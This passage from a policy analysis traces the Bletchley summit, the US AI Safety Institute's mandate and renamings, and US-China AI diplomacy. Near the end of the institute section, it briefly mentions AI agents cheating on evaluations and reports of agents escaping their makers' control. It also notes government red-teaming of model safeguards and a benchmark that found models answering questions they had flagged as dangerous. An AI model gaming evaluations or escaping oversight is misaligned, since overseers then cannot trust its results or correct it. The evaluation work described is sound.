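If the wider definition drew attention away from catastrophe, news coverage should show some sign of it. The evidence is mixed. In *ICYMI*, its round-up of coverage, the White House promoted the New York Times headline "Existential Harm From A.I.? It's Already Here, Says Harris". The headline applies "existential" to present harms, which is the shift in meaning that the critics feared.

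Other reports covered both everyday harms and catastrophic risks. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle 'full spectrum' of AI* described measures against everyday threats "as well as those to the human race". Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action on "full spectrum" of AI* (2023) opened with dangers to the public and democracy, then quoted Harris on cyberattacks and weapons that could endanger millions. Readers learned about the catastrophic risks from a story they might not otherwise have seen, and a speaker with a narrower definition of safety might not have given the speech.

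Harris's supporters focused on the parts of her message they already cared about. In July 2024, when she looked likely to become the Democratic candidate for president, Transformer emphasised that she had acknowledged a threat to humanity's existence. That month, the director of the Tech Oversight Project (2024) praised her as "a champion for AI safety" and for protecting Americans from harms "happening right now", without mentioning catastrophe. A definition that includes each group's concern helps build a coalition but does little to make either group take up the other's concern.

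The far more familiar complaint was that attention to existential risk distracts from AI's existing harms, rather than the other way round. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects examples of this complaint from 2023 but argues that interest in existential risk had probably not had this effect. Among the examples, Lauren Goodlad warned of "far-fetched risks" diverting attention from existing harms, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not want speculation about the future to crowd out "proximate challenges".

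Both complaints assume that the total amount of public concern about AI is fixed, so that concern about one danger can grow only if concern about another shrinks. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give some reason to doubt this. But they did not mainly test whether talk of immediate harms makes people less worried about extinction, so Harris's critics could still be right that her emphasis had that effect.

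The argument that Harris's definition drew money away from catastrophic-risk research is weaker. The foundations that answered her call pledged money to priorities such as workers' rights and democracy, with no mention of catastrophic risk. But the pledges diverted money from catastrophic-risk research only if the foundations would otherwise have funded it, and nothing in the White House announcement suggests that they would have.

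### Why the two speakers differed

The simplest explanation is that Raimondo was addressing delegates the British had invited to discuss frontier AI, while Harris was speaking at the embassy to guests from companies, universities, civil society and partner governments. If that was the whole reason, Harris would probably have moved closer to Raimondo's subject once she joined the leaders at Bletchley. The briefing suggests she planned to move further away. Another delegation's notes from the room would show whether she did.

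The administration may instead have divided the topics between Harris and Raimondo. Harris told her London audience that she would take part in the summit the next day but would speak "more broadly" that afternoon, and her speech and Raimondo's describe almost entirely different harms. That could also have happened if each woman had simply talked about her own job. Raimondo's department was to run the new institute and collect reports from frontier developers, while Harris had spent part of the summer meeting union and civil rights leaders. Drafts of the speeches or a memo assigning topics would show whether the split was planned.

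Real disagreement is also possible, and Harris's consistency is the best evidence for it. She made the same argument to embassy guests, to reporters and, four weeks later, to a business audience in New York, which suggests she believed it. But it is unclear how much she disagreed about. Her remark that a conflict with machines was "not a current threat" matches what participants in the summit's session on loss of control concluded about existing models, and like them she left open that later models might be different. They differed over how much of a government's time a future danger deserved. Comments by White House or Commerce officials on the draft speeches would help clarify this, particularly if they showed that Harris's office had cut a proposed passage on loss of control.

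Domestic politics may have played a part. The political commentator Matthew Yglesias, quoted in Mowshowitz's post on the order, suggested that journalists should give the administration's AI safety efforts little coverage, because a high profile would lead Republicans to oppose them. An official who shared that worry might have preferred to talk about fraud against the elderly while the government quietly wrote rules for frontier models. The policy and the speech are both consistent with this explanation, but there is no evidence that Harris reasoned this way.

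On the public evidence, the best explanation for the speeches is that Harris and Raimondo, who had different interests, divided the work between them. This is consistent with the fact that neither rejected what the other said. It explains less well why catastrophe disappeared from the briefing on 2 November, when Raimondo had already spoken and Harris was the senior American present.

A word count cannot measure policy. In London, Harris said that AI developers would have to submit safety test results to the government. That sentence refers to the order's most concrete legal duty on frontier developers, but it scores zero in the table because it names no harm. Her four questions about what is "existential" score four, although they created no duty. The critics can show that she broadened the word's meaning and, on the second day, shifted the emphasis. To show that she also weakened the effort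 to prevent a catastrophe, they would need to find a frontier measure that the administration dropped, delayed or underfunded for the sake of the wider definition.

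## Was the US AI Safety Institute built to deal with frontier risk?

Harris and Raimondo both announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023. It was the only item in Harris's package clearly connected to the most advanced models. If the administration wanted the institute to find out what those models could do, it was putting an organisation behind its warnings about catastrophe. Harris's critics have a stronger case if the institute was mainly meant to write guidance on watermarks and biased algorithms.

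### Who announced it, and when

Raimondo announced the institute at Bletchley in the morning, and Harris repeated the announcement in London that afternoon. The Commerce Department issued a press release the same day. Sandle and Holton attributed the announcement to Raimondo, while Frank, in CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, attributed it to Harris. A speaker at a workshop on 17 November named both in official remarks published by NIST (2023).

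The officials also differed on whether the institute existed yet. Harris said she and Biden had established it. The White House wrote that the administration "is establishing" it, and both Raimondo and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) used the future tense. The future tense was accurate because, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (a wiki, and so a weak source), the institute got its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, only in February 2024 and its first budget, $10 million, in March. TIME gave the same budget figure.

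### What the executive order did

Executive Order 14110 doesn't mention a safety institute, although the Commerce Department's headline began "At the Direction of President Biden" and Harris had given Biden and herself the credit for the institute. In the order, Biden gave tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, and set a deadline of 270 days for the main ones. NIST had to write guidelines for developing and deploying AI safely, produce benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, with a focus on those that could cause harm, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity, and explain how developers of the largest models should carry out red-teaming. Under other parts of the order, the department had to work on labelling AI-generated content and measuring privacy protections.

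Raimondo set up the institute to do this work, and her department wrote that it would support the responsibilities Biden's executive order had assigned to Commerce. When Trump revoked the order in January 2025, the institute lost the instructions behind much of its work but survived, because the order had not created it. No law had created it either, so the next Commerce Secretary could rename it and rewrite its duties without asking Congress.

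The order would also have given NIST's guidance more influence than voluntary guidance usually has, because it required companies building the largest models to report the results of red-teaming tests based on that guidance to the government. Whoever wrote the guidance would have helped decide what the government learned about frontier models.

### The mandate in three versions

| Description, 1 November 2023 | Work on frontier risk | Work on everyday harms |
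|---|---|---|
| Raimondo, at Bletchley | Places to test for known risks and "emerging risks at the frontier"; a consortium with a "frontier AI safety mission" | None mentioned |
| White House fact sheet | Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities; evaluations, including red-teaming | Guidance on watermarking, authenticating content, discrimination, transparency and privacy |
| U.S. Department of Commerce release | Evaluating "the most advanced AI models" in particular | Standards for authenticating AI-generated content; help for researchers in addressing "known impacts" |

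In the London speech, Harris briefly described the institute as a body that would set rigorous standards for testing the safety of AI models for public use. Her staff's fact sheet was far more detailed and gave the institute the widest mandate of the three.

However, the fact sheet treated the two kinds of risk differently. The institute would test for dangerous capabilities itself, by building benchmarks, conducting evaluations and attacking models to find their flaws. For discrimination, watermarking and privacy, it would write technical guidance for "regulators considering rulemaking and enforcement". This difference makes sense because the United States already had agencies that enforced the law on housing, employment and consumer fraud, and they might need help to measure bias in a lending algorithm. It had no agency responsible for finding out whether a new model could help someone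 build a weapon.

The institute depended on other agencies for the everyday part of its mandate, because nobody would need its guidance on discriminatory algorithms if regulators stopped writing rules about them. It depended on AI companies for the frontier part, because it could not test an unreleased model without the developer's help.

Frank thought the institute's main job was to turn NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems, into specific steps for evaluating and reducing those risks. In Frank's view, this could eventually support rulemaking "in every agency" of the federal government. That is a fair reading of the fact sheet, but it fits Raimondo's speech poorly. Raimondo, whose department would run the institute, mentioned neither regulators nor any harm outside frontier AI.

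### What a standards agency can and cannot do

NIST mostly works by defining how to measure something, publishing the method, and leaving companies to adopt it. Many do, because customers ask for it or because a regulator or government purchasing office later requires it. Raimondo appealed to this tradition at Bletchley when she praised NIST's record of "scientifically grounded definitions, metrics, and frameworks".

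Frontier AI needed this sort of work because a company's claim that its model passed a safety test means little unless outsiders know what the test measured, how hard the testers tried and what counted as a pass. An agency that settles those questions lets people compare different developers' claims.

But NIST can't order a company to hand over a model, fine it for refusing, or stop it from releasing one that fails testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, contrasts AI with cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national safety standards. With only NIST's powers, it would have to ask manufacturers to lend it cars and could not keep dangerous ones off the road.

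These limits matter most for closed models, which a company runs on its own computers. Nobody outside the company can examine one before release unless the company agrees. Some developers instead publish their models' weights for anyone to download. The institute can test these open-weight models without permission, but only after release, when the developer can't take back the copies people have already downloaded.

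A testing body without legal powers can have advantages. Engineers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot punish their employer, and British officials had already obtained access to models by persuasion. But a careless company, whose models most need testing, can decline to take part. While the executive order stood, the government could at least require such a company to report the results of its own tests. After the order was revoked in January 2025, the government could no longer use it to require those reports.

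### The British institute and the 2024 agreement

The UK AI Safety Institute had no power to block a model either, but its purpose was more clearly scientific. As Frank described it, the British body would study new types of AI, publish its findings and have priority access to the most advanced computers. He called the institutes complementary, with the American one focused on policy and the British one on the research frontier. Both planned to work with foreign partners, but he saw this as the main purpose only of the British institute.

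By April 2024, Britain had also committed more than ten times as much money as the United States. In November 2026, the Associated Press called the American body "tiny" and put its annual budget at about one-eighth that of its British counterpart.

Raimondo and Donelan agreed on 1 April 2024 that the institutes would jointly develop tests for the most advanced models. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, the agreement took effect immediately and covered basic research as well as shared methods, information and staff. The two sides also intended to run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model.

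That last commitment was modest, since anyone can test a publicly available model. Raimondo described the partnership in grander terms, saying it would speed up work on "the full spectrum of risks", to society as well as to national security. Harris had earlier used the same phrase in London. But all the joint work in the announcement was about evaluating advanced models, and none of it specifically concerned discrimination, fraud or privacy.

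At the signing, Raimondo predicted further partnerships that would grow into a global network of scientific bodies. An international network of institutes followed, and it has since dropped "safety" from its name as well.

### What the institute did in its first year

Raimondo had promised a consortium of outside partners, and the department held a workshop for it just over two weeks after the summit. The speaker at the workshop said the consortium's members would develop methods and best practices to help industry set its own standards, covering AI capabilities, content authentication, and workforce skills. The consortium had more than 280 members by December 2024, according to the EA Crux wiki. A group that large can gather expertise and win acceptance for a standard, but it can't confidentially test an unreleased model.

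The institute needed the cooperation of individual companies to test their models. In August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on research and testing, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements came about nine months after the institute was announced and five months after it received its first funding, which was quick for an organisation with a small budget and no legal powers.

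The institute published its first evaluation with its British partner in November 2024. The two teams had examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They tested whether the model could assist with biological work that someone might misuse, and how well it could carry out cyberattacks and do software engineering and AI research. They also tried to get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests. In December the institutes published a similar evaluation of OpenAI's o1, covering biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development.

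The institute's choice of tests is the best evidence of what it was for. With a small staff and access to two leading developers, its scientists looked for dangerous capabilities and did not test for discrimination or invasions of privacy. Most of these tests relate to misuse. Skill at AI research also matters for loss of control, because a system that can help build its successors may improve faster than people can check it.

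Work on the everyday part of the mandate continued in 2024, when NIST published a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, as the order required. Following the division in the fact sheet, NIST wrote guidance about everyday harms, and the institute tested for frontier ones.

### Lutnick's new name and new reasons

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

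This description of the institute was inaccurate. The institute never had the power to censor or regulate anybody, and companies could ignore its standards. Lutnick may have been thinking of Biden's AI policy as a whole, including the reporting rule that Trump had already revoked. A week earlier, at an awards ceremony, he had described the institute's purpose in terms that Raimondo might have used. According to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, he said that people wanted somewhere to ask "Is this a safe model?", and that the government would not regulate the answer.

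Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the change "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That description is reasonably accurate for the work of testing dangerous capabilities. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

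The remaining tasks had little to do with the institute that Raimondo had described. CAISI would compare American AI with that of "adversary" countries and look for backdoors and foreign influence in those countries' models. Raimondo's successor also wanted the organisation to help secure American dominance of international standards and to represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, whereas Raimondo had hoped at Bletchley for policy alignment across the globe.

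Lutnick's list has no tasks on watermarking, discrimination, transparency or privacy. It doesn't mention loss of control either. The closest it comes is "covert, malicious behavior", which refers to something a hostile government might have planted in foreign systems. The word "demonstrable" may have been meant to exclude loss of control, which many people still regarded as speculative in 2025.

### The centre in late 2026

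By mid-October 2026 CAISI had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed a campaign Trump started in September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the Homeland Security secretary correcting, apparently half in jest, a reporter who had said "AI". This second renaming changed little except the vocabulary. The tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

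Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre for fiscal 2026, the same amount the institute had started with. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called even that "insufficient". He proposed amendments to raise the figure to $100 million a year and remove the bill's cap on hiring technical experts, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also asked for it to have more money.

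The centre's leadership has been unstable. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

It has also become less clear who is in charge of the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and his national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.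 Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it more influence and money. Both are possible, but the first would matter more, because the centre cannot compel anyone and so depends on people trusting its results.

Despite this, the testing programme expanded. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the centre evaluate their models before release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* adds that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The centre now had agreements with five leading American developers, up from two under Biden.

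CAISI also tests Chinese models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, found that the model was probably the most capable open-weight system when it was released three weeks earlier. Overall, it was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before, and its cyber capabilities resembled those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only four months old. The assessment called GLM-5.2's safeguards and security "mixed". Such assessments serve both to warn about models that criminals can download and to show Washington how far behind China is. Testing dangerous capabilities was not among the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI in an official presentation that March. They were tracking competition with China, the spread of American AI at home, its spread abroad, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries.

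FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 realistic chemistry questions that the company Scale AI built with the centre and published on 28 October. The answers could help a legitimate chemist or someone with worse intentions. The questions measure "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do unaided. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best answered about two-thirds correctly.

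Scale's researchers also expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but they found no such pattern. In most cases, models answered even the questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Scale sells testing services and has an interest in showing that governments need more of them. The finding is specific enough for others to check if they can get the questions, which Scale is withholding so that developers can't train their models on them. Scale says that the government chose chemistry as the subject and that the idea for the partnership went back to the institute's early days.

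It is less certain whether outsiders will see the centre's own results. NIST was still publishing guidance under the centre's new name in November, including a draft on how to evaluate uplift, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it wrote that month that the centre had "stopped publishing its research" and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. The complaint is more persuasive about results for particular models, since the July assessment of GLM-5.2 was still the featured news item on the centre's page in late November. The White House has been secretive about related work, too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that officials had finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August and not released it.

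### Which part of the mandate lasted longer

| Task announced in November 2023 | In the June 2025 task list? | Work in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Yes, where they threaten national security | Agreements with three more developers; tests of Chinese models; DualChem |
| Guidelines and best practices | Yes, for security | Draft guidance on evaluating uplift |
| Research with the British institute | Not by name | Joint work with the renamed UK AI Security Institute |
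| Authenticating and watermarking content | No | A House bill would give NIST research on the origin of digital content |
| Reducing discrimination | No | None in NIST's recent AI news |
| Privacy-preserving AI | No | A research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology |

The institute's work on frontier risk has lasted longer than its work on everyday harms. By June 2025, nineteen months after Harris's speech, the organisation's official tasks no longer included any of the everyday harms in the White House fact sheet. They still included the evaluation of dangerous capabilities, which had survived a change of president and would soon survive a second change of name. The simplest explanation is that both administrations regarded biological, chemical and cyber weapons as matters of national security but disagreed about whether algorithmic discrimination was the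 federal government's business. The structure of the original mandate probably contributed too, because the work on everyday harms was meant for regulators and the new administration did not want new regulation.

Raimondo gave the consortium a "frontier AI safety mission", but it now focuses on innovation and adoption. Its six task groups still deal with measurement and evaluation.

The frontier part also shrank, mainly to the effort against misuse, which Harris, Raimondo and Lutnick had all endorsed in some form. The official tasks do not separately list Raimondo's other danger, that a system "may not operate as we intend", but the centre has begun to work on it in practice. Its research blog discusses AI agents that cheat on evaluations, and since the second renaming the centre has published practices for responding to incidents that occur while developers are training and testing their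 models. It published them during a year of repeated reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control.

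## What did it mean to sign alongside China?

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Raimondo's department tightened its limits on exports of advanced computer chips to China. On 1 November, she and a Chinese vice minister spoke from the same stage about managing the AI that those chips make possible, and both governments joined the Declaration. Sunak treated China's signature as one of his main achievements. For the United States, its value depended on whether the two countries could cooperate on AI safety while Washington was trying to slow China's progress in AI.

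### The quarrel over the invitation

James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, defended inviting China in September 2023. In a statement carried in VOA's *Britain Invites China to Its Global AI Summit*, he said Britain could not protect its public from AI's dangers "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". He had recently become the most senior British minister to visit China in five years, and he also wanted China's help with climate change and economic instability. The timing was awkward because the public had just learned that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for China.

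Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor as prime minister, wrote to ask him to reconsider. She wanted Britain to work with its allies instead of "those seeking to subvert freedom and democracy", according to Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023). She also warned that China had a "fundamentally different attitude" to AI. Some other British lawmakers asked whether a technological rival and military threat belonged in meetings about sensitive technology.

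Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered the worry about sensitive technology. In City AM's *UK minister*, he said that the summit was about safety and "absolutely not" about advancing the technology, which Britain would want to share only with allies. This distinction works well enough for a general discussion of risks but less well for testing, because anyone who learns exactly how a tester got a model to help with a dangerous pathogen also learns how to do it. Berry's argument therefore supported inviting China to some of the summit, but not necessarily all of it.

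Sunak argued that no strategy for AI could be serious unless it at least tried to engage all the leading AI powers. At the end of the summit, he recalled that some people had said he should not invite China and others that he would never get an agreement with it. "Both were wrong", he said. China's signature proved the second group wrong, but it did little to address Truss's objection. She had opposed China as a partner and had not predicted that it would refuse to sign a statement.

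The United States was less enthusiastic than Britain about China attending. Cleverly argued that the summit needed China, while Politico reported that US and EU officials would prefer China to be absent. The spokesperson for the president's National Security Council then said the United States was "fine" with China attending, so it may have accepted China's presence without wanting it.

Other evidence makes the reported preference believable. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) described Washington's usual approach as restricting rivals' access to advanced AI and coordinating with a smaller group of allies through forums such as the G7. Chatham House noted that people expected Britain to stay close to the American position on China, so the invitation looked like a departure.

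US trade policy put China's attendance at greater risk than American officials' views of the guest list did. Two days before the summit, Chatham House wrote that China had accepted the invitation but seemed to be leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute, particularly because of the new US chip controls.

### Wu's speech

China sent Wu Zhaohui, its vice minister of science and technology. At the opening session he said China was willing to talk to all sides about regulating AI and to help build a global framework for governing it. He called for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels" and added, "We should ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

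Wu thus came closer to the summit's concern about loss of control than Harris did in London that afternoon. He and Raimondo both wanted some form of testing, and both presented AI as a problem that no country could handle alone. But Wu did not say what he meant by "human control". The phrase could refer to keeping a model from resisting correction by its makers, or just to letting the authorities supervise a chatbot's answers.

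Wu was more specific about who should have the technology. He said that countries of every size "have equal rights to develop and use AI" and called for making AI technologies available to the public "on open source terms", Coulter and Sandle reported for Reuters. ITPro reported that he also wanted developing countries to have more say in governing AI.

Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Henshall that the first of these remarks alluded to the American chip controls. He saw a second disagreement in Wu's call for open release. China had benefited from the open publication of models, but some people in the West were moving away from it because they feared misuse. The practice Wu defended makes misuse, one of the two main dangers discussed at the summit, harder to contain.

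The Chinese delegation also used the summit to promote its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which China had launched on 18 October. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report by the Chinese state media outlet CGTN, said the delegation urged countries to attach "equal importance to development and security" and to build a governance framework with universal participation. On both points, China was appealing to governments outside the G7, many of which had more reason to worry about falling behind in AI than about controlling a frontier model.

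### The October chip controls

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips at once. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to the best of them, but the American chipmaker Nvidia designed slightly weaker versions that it could still sell there. On 17 October 2023 the department closed much of this loophole with new limits on the sale and resale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of violating the principles of competition and a market economy.

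Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative the next day. It called for collaboration on AI and opposed barriers and "unilateral coercive measures", which Chatham House took as a reference to the American controls. The proposal Wu brought to the summit was therefore partly a response to Raimondo's department. Neither government dropped its position to sign the Declaration, and the text did not require them to.

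Drexel thought the controls mattered far more than the signatures. He said that the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China", and that anyone who saw the two countries coming together on AI at Bletchley was overlooking this larger conflict. He added that American diplomats often complained that Beijing subordinated shared problems, such as climate change, space debris and biological risks, to its wider contest with the United States. If they are right, China might treat AI safety the same way.

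Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher who had complained that the Declaration gave few details, was more hopeful. He argued that two governments can cooperate without good relations if they have one interest in common, and pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while they were bitter rivals.

The precedent shows that rivals can reach an agreement, but it fits the American position in 2023 imperfectly. Both superpowers already had nuclear weapons, and the treaty let them keep these while discouraging other countries from acquiring them. With the chip controls, by contrast, the United States was trying to hold back the country it wanted as a partner. The analogy is closer for misuse by terrorists and criminals, because neither government wants them to have a model that can help make a weapon.

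Drexel suggested one way the controls might encourage cooperation. If Chinese leaders decided they could not keep up with American AI while the restrictions lasted, they might press for strict international safety rules to slow the United States down. American officials would then have reason to suspect even good Chinese safety proposals.

Trager also doubted that restricting exports would be enough to govern AI, although he thought many people in the US government hoped it would be. CAISI's July 2026 assessment supports him, putting China's best open-weight model only about six months behind its American equivalent. The gap might have been smaller without the controls, but China still mattered to the safety of frontier AI.

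### Where Wu was on 2 November

News reports differed on whether China took part in the second day. That Thursday, Reuters reported that Chinese representatives "were not included in the second day of talks". The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported only that China was not invited to the "more sensitive discussions". Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph.

On Friday Wu's ministry said that he had been there after all. In the words of The Japan Times (2023), China had attended a "top-level ministerial meeting" on Thursday, although Britain had not listed it among the "like-minded" participants. The ministry referred questions about the arrangements to the British government, whose spokesperson would not discuss individual countries. A later commentary in the South China Morning Post also said that Chinese officials attended both days. Hall and Ray went further, writing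 that Wu attended the closed meetings of government leaders.

Most of the contradiction disappears if Wu attended one meeting and missed another. According to the UK government programme, Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts on 2 November, while Donelan would "in parallel" meet her international counterparts to agree next steps. The National (2023) named the governments and organisations expected at Sunak's first session, which included the United States, the European Union and the United Nations but not China.

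British officials also published summaries of that day's roundtables. Donelan chaired one on future collaboration and co-chaired another with Cleverly. In the first, some ministers raised the danger of deepfakes in coming elections, and participants wanted countries to name representatives to the panel advising Bengio's scientific report. Wu, a Chinese vice minister, would have suited these meetings in both rank and subject. But the summaries do not list participants, so his presence in Donelan's meetings and absence from Sunak's are inferences.

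China's part in the summit went beyond the Declaration but stopped short of the most sensitive practical work. Two agreements were reached that day. In *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the chair's statement on the scientific report, the UK government wrote that "the countries represented at Bletchley Park", which included China, had agreed to support the report. But only "a number of countries", in the words of the chair's summary, agreed to the plan for testing new models, and China was not one of them.

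Britain seems to have left China out of the testing talks deliberately. On the first day Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". When a reporter asked Sunak why China had not been invited to discuss testing, he did not dispute the premise. He said it had been right to invite China to "some parts" of the summit, and that Britain's policy was to engage with Beijing where possible while protecting itself against risks. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing plan, so China might have refused even if it had been asked.

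The smaller group also made practical sense. None of the ten companies in the testing statement was Chinese, and the plan relied on governments overseeing developers in their own countries. China could have promised to test its own companies' models, but that would have meant exchanging results with the United States, which was restricting its access to chips. The arrangement suited the United States well, because it could agree with China in one setting that AI might be catastrophic and discuss what to do about its own companies' models in another.

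### What the signature cost and bought

The United States gave up very little by signing. The Declaration did not change the chip controls, did not require anyone to share technology, and allowed for different national approaches. The signing is therefore weak evidence that the United States had begun to treat China as a partner.

By signing alongside China, the United States mainly conceded recognition. China gained a place among the governments that would define the risks of frontier AI, and an audience for its own proposals. The British chair's summary listed China's Global AI Governance Initiative among other national and regional projects. A few days later the state-owned newspaper China Daily (2023) described the initiative as similar in spirit to the Declaration, citing the passage about using AI for good "in an inclusive manner". The comparison is selective, because the initiative's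 central claim is that all countries have a right to develop AI, whatever their political system. The Declaration's wording on inclusion was broad enough for Beijing to endorse without giving up that claim, and for Washington to endorse without agreeing to sell China chips.

In return, the United States got China's agreement to a statement that named loss of control and the possibility of catastrophe. China could no longer easily dismiss those dangers as a Western preoccupation, and people inside China who worried about them could point to their own government's signature. Officials in Washington could also answer the argument that any American caution hands the lead to a rival with no safety concerns of its own.

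The Carnegie Endowment wrote in October 2024 that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since Bletchley. It noted that Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for measures to prevent loss of human control, and that China's leaders had repeatedly praised the summit's role in international governance. Carnegie had helped with the summit, so it had reason to think well of it, but the officials' public statements are easy to check. It is uncertain how much of this China would have said anyway.

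Some Chinese concern about advanced AI was older than the summit, so Bletchley may not have changed anyone's mind. In a paper dated 26 October 2023, several Chinese academics, including the eminent computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined others in calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel found this striking because the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and he suspected that the academics had cleared it with officials first. If so, Beijing may already have been worried. He also suggested, less generously, that China might be taking part in AI safety discussions to gain time to develop its own systems.

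China's signature was more informative than one from a country with no advanced AI developers, but less informative than it might seem. Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology at George Washington University, told Henshall that China and the United States were the two major developers of some frontier models. He also said that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed ErnieBot, its rival from the Chinese company Baidu, even in Chinese. A government whose companies are behind has less to lose from a statement that urges the leaders to be cautious. In that respect, the United States had more to lose than China by signing the same statement, though neither had much to lose.

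### Woodside, Geneva and the talks of 2026

On 15 November 2023, two weeks after the summit, Biden met Xi at Woodside in California. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. The timing is weak evidence that the summit led to this agreement, even though both countries had just accepted at Bletchley that such risks existed. Each government had adopted its own AI policy in October, and the leaders of the two largest AI powers had reason to discuss the subject without prompting from Britain. Trager, speaking before the Woodside meeting, treated talks between the two countries as a separate track that future summits might complement.

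The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials raised China's "misuse of AI", and the Chinese side complained about American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS. Washington called the discussion "candid and constructive", and Beijing also called it constructive. Washington said the two sides had compared their approaches to AI safety and risk management. That subject was on the Declaration's agenda, but the dispute that Wu had raised at Bletchley six months earlier had not eased.

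In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment addresses loss of control over AI in its most dangerous setting, and it is narrower and clearer than anything in the Declaration. But such a rule also has an obvious source in decades of nuclear diplomacy, which can explain the agreement without Bletchley.

The link to Bletchley is much easier to document among American allies. At the next summit, in May 2024, the ten countries and the European Union that had joined the testing statement agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety, again without China. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) explicitly refers back to the leaders' session at Bletchley. This smaller group's cooperation clearly grew out of the summit and produced new institutes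 and shared work.

The wider agreement held up less well. Fifteen months after Raimondo and Wu shared a stage, China signed the Paris summit's declaration and the United States did not (Hallam, 2025, *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote in RUSI's commentary on Paris that cooperation between the United States and China looked "more distant than ever". By July 2026, Brookings (2026) saw a widening divide between them in a summer of separate gatherings, including a G7 meeting with AI executives and a world AI conference in China.

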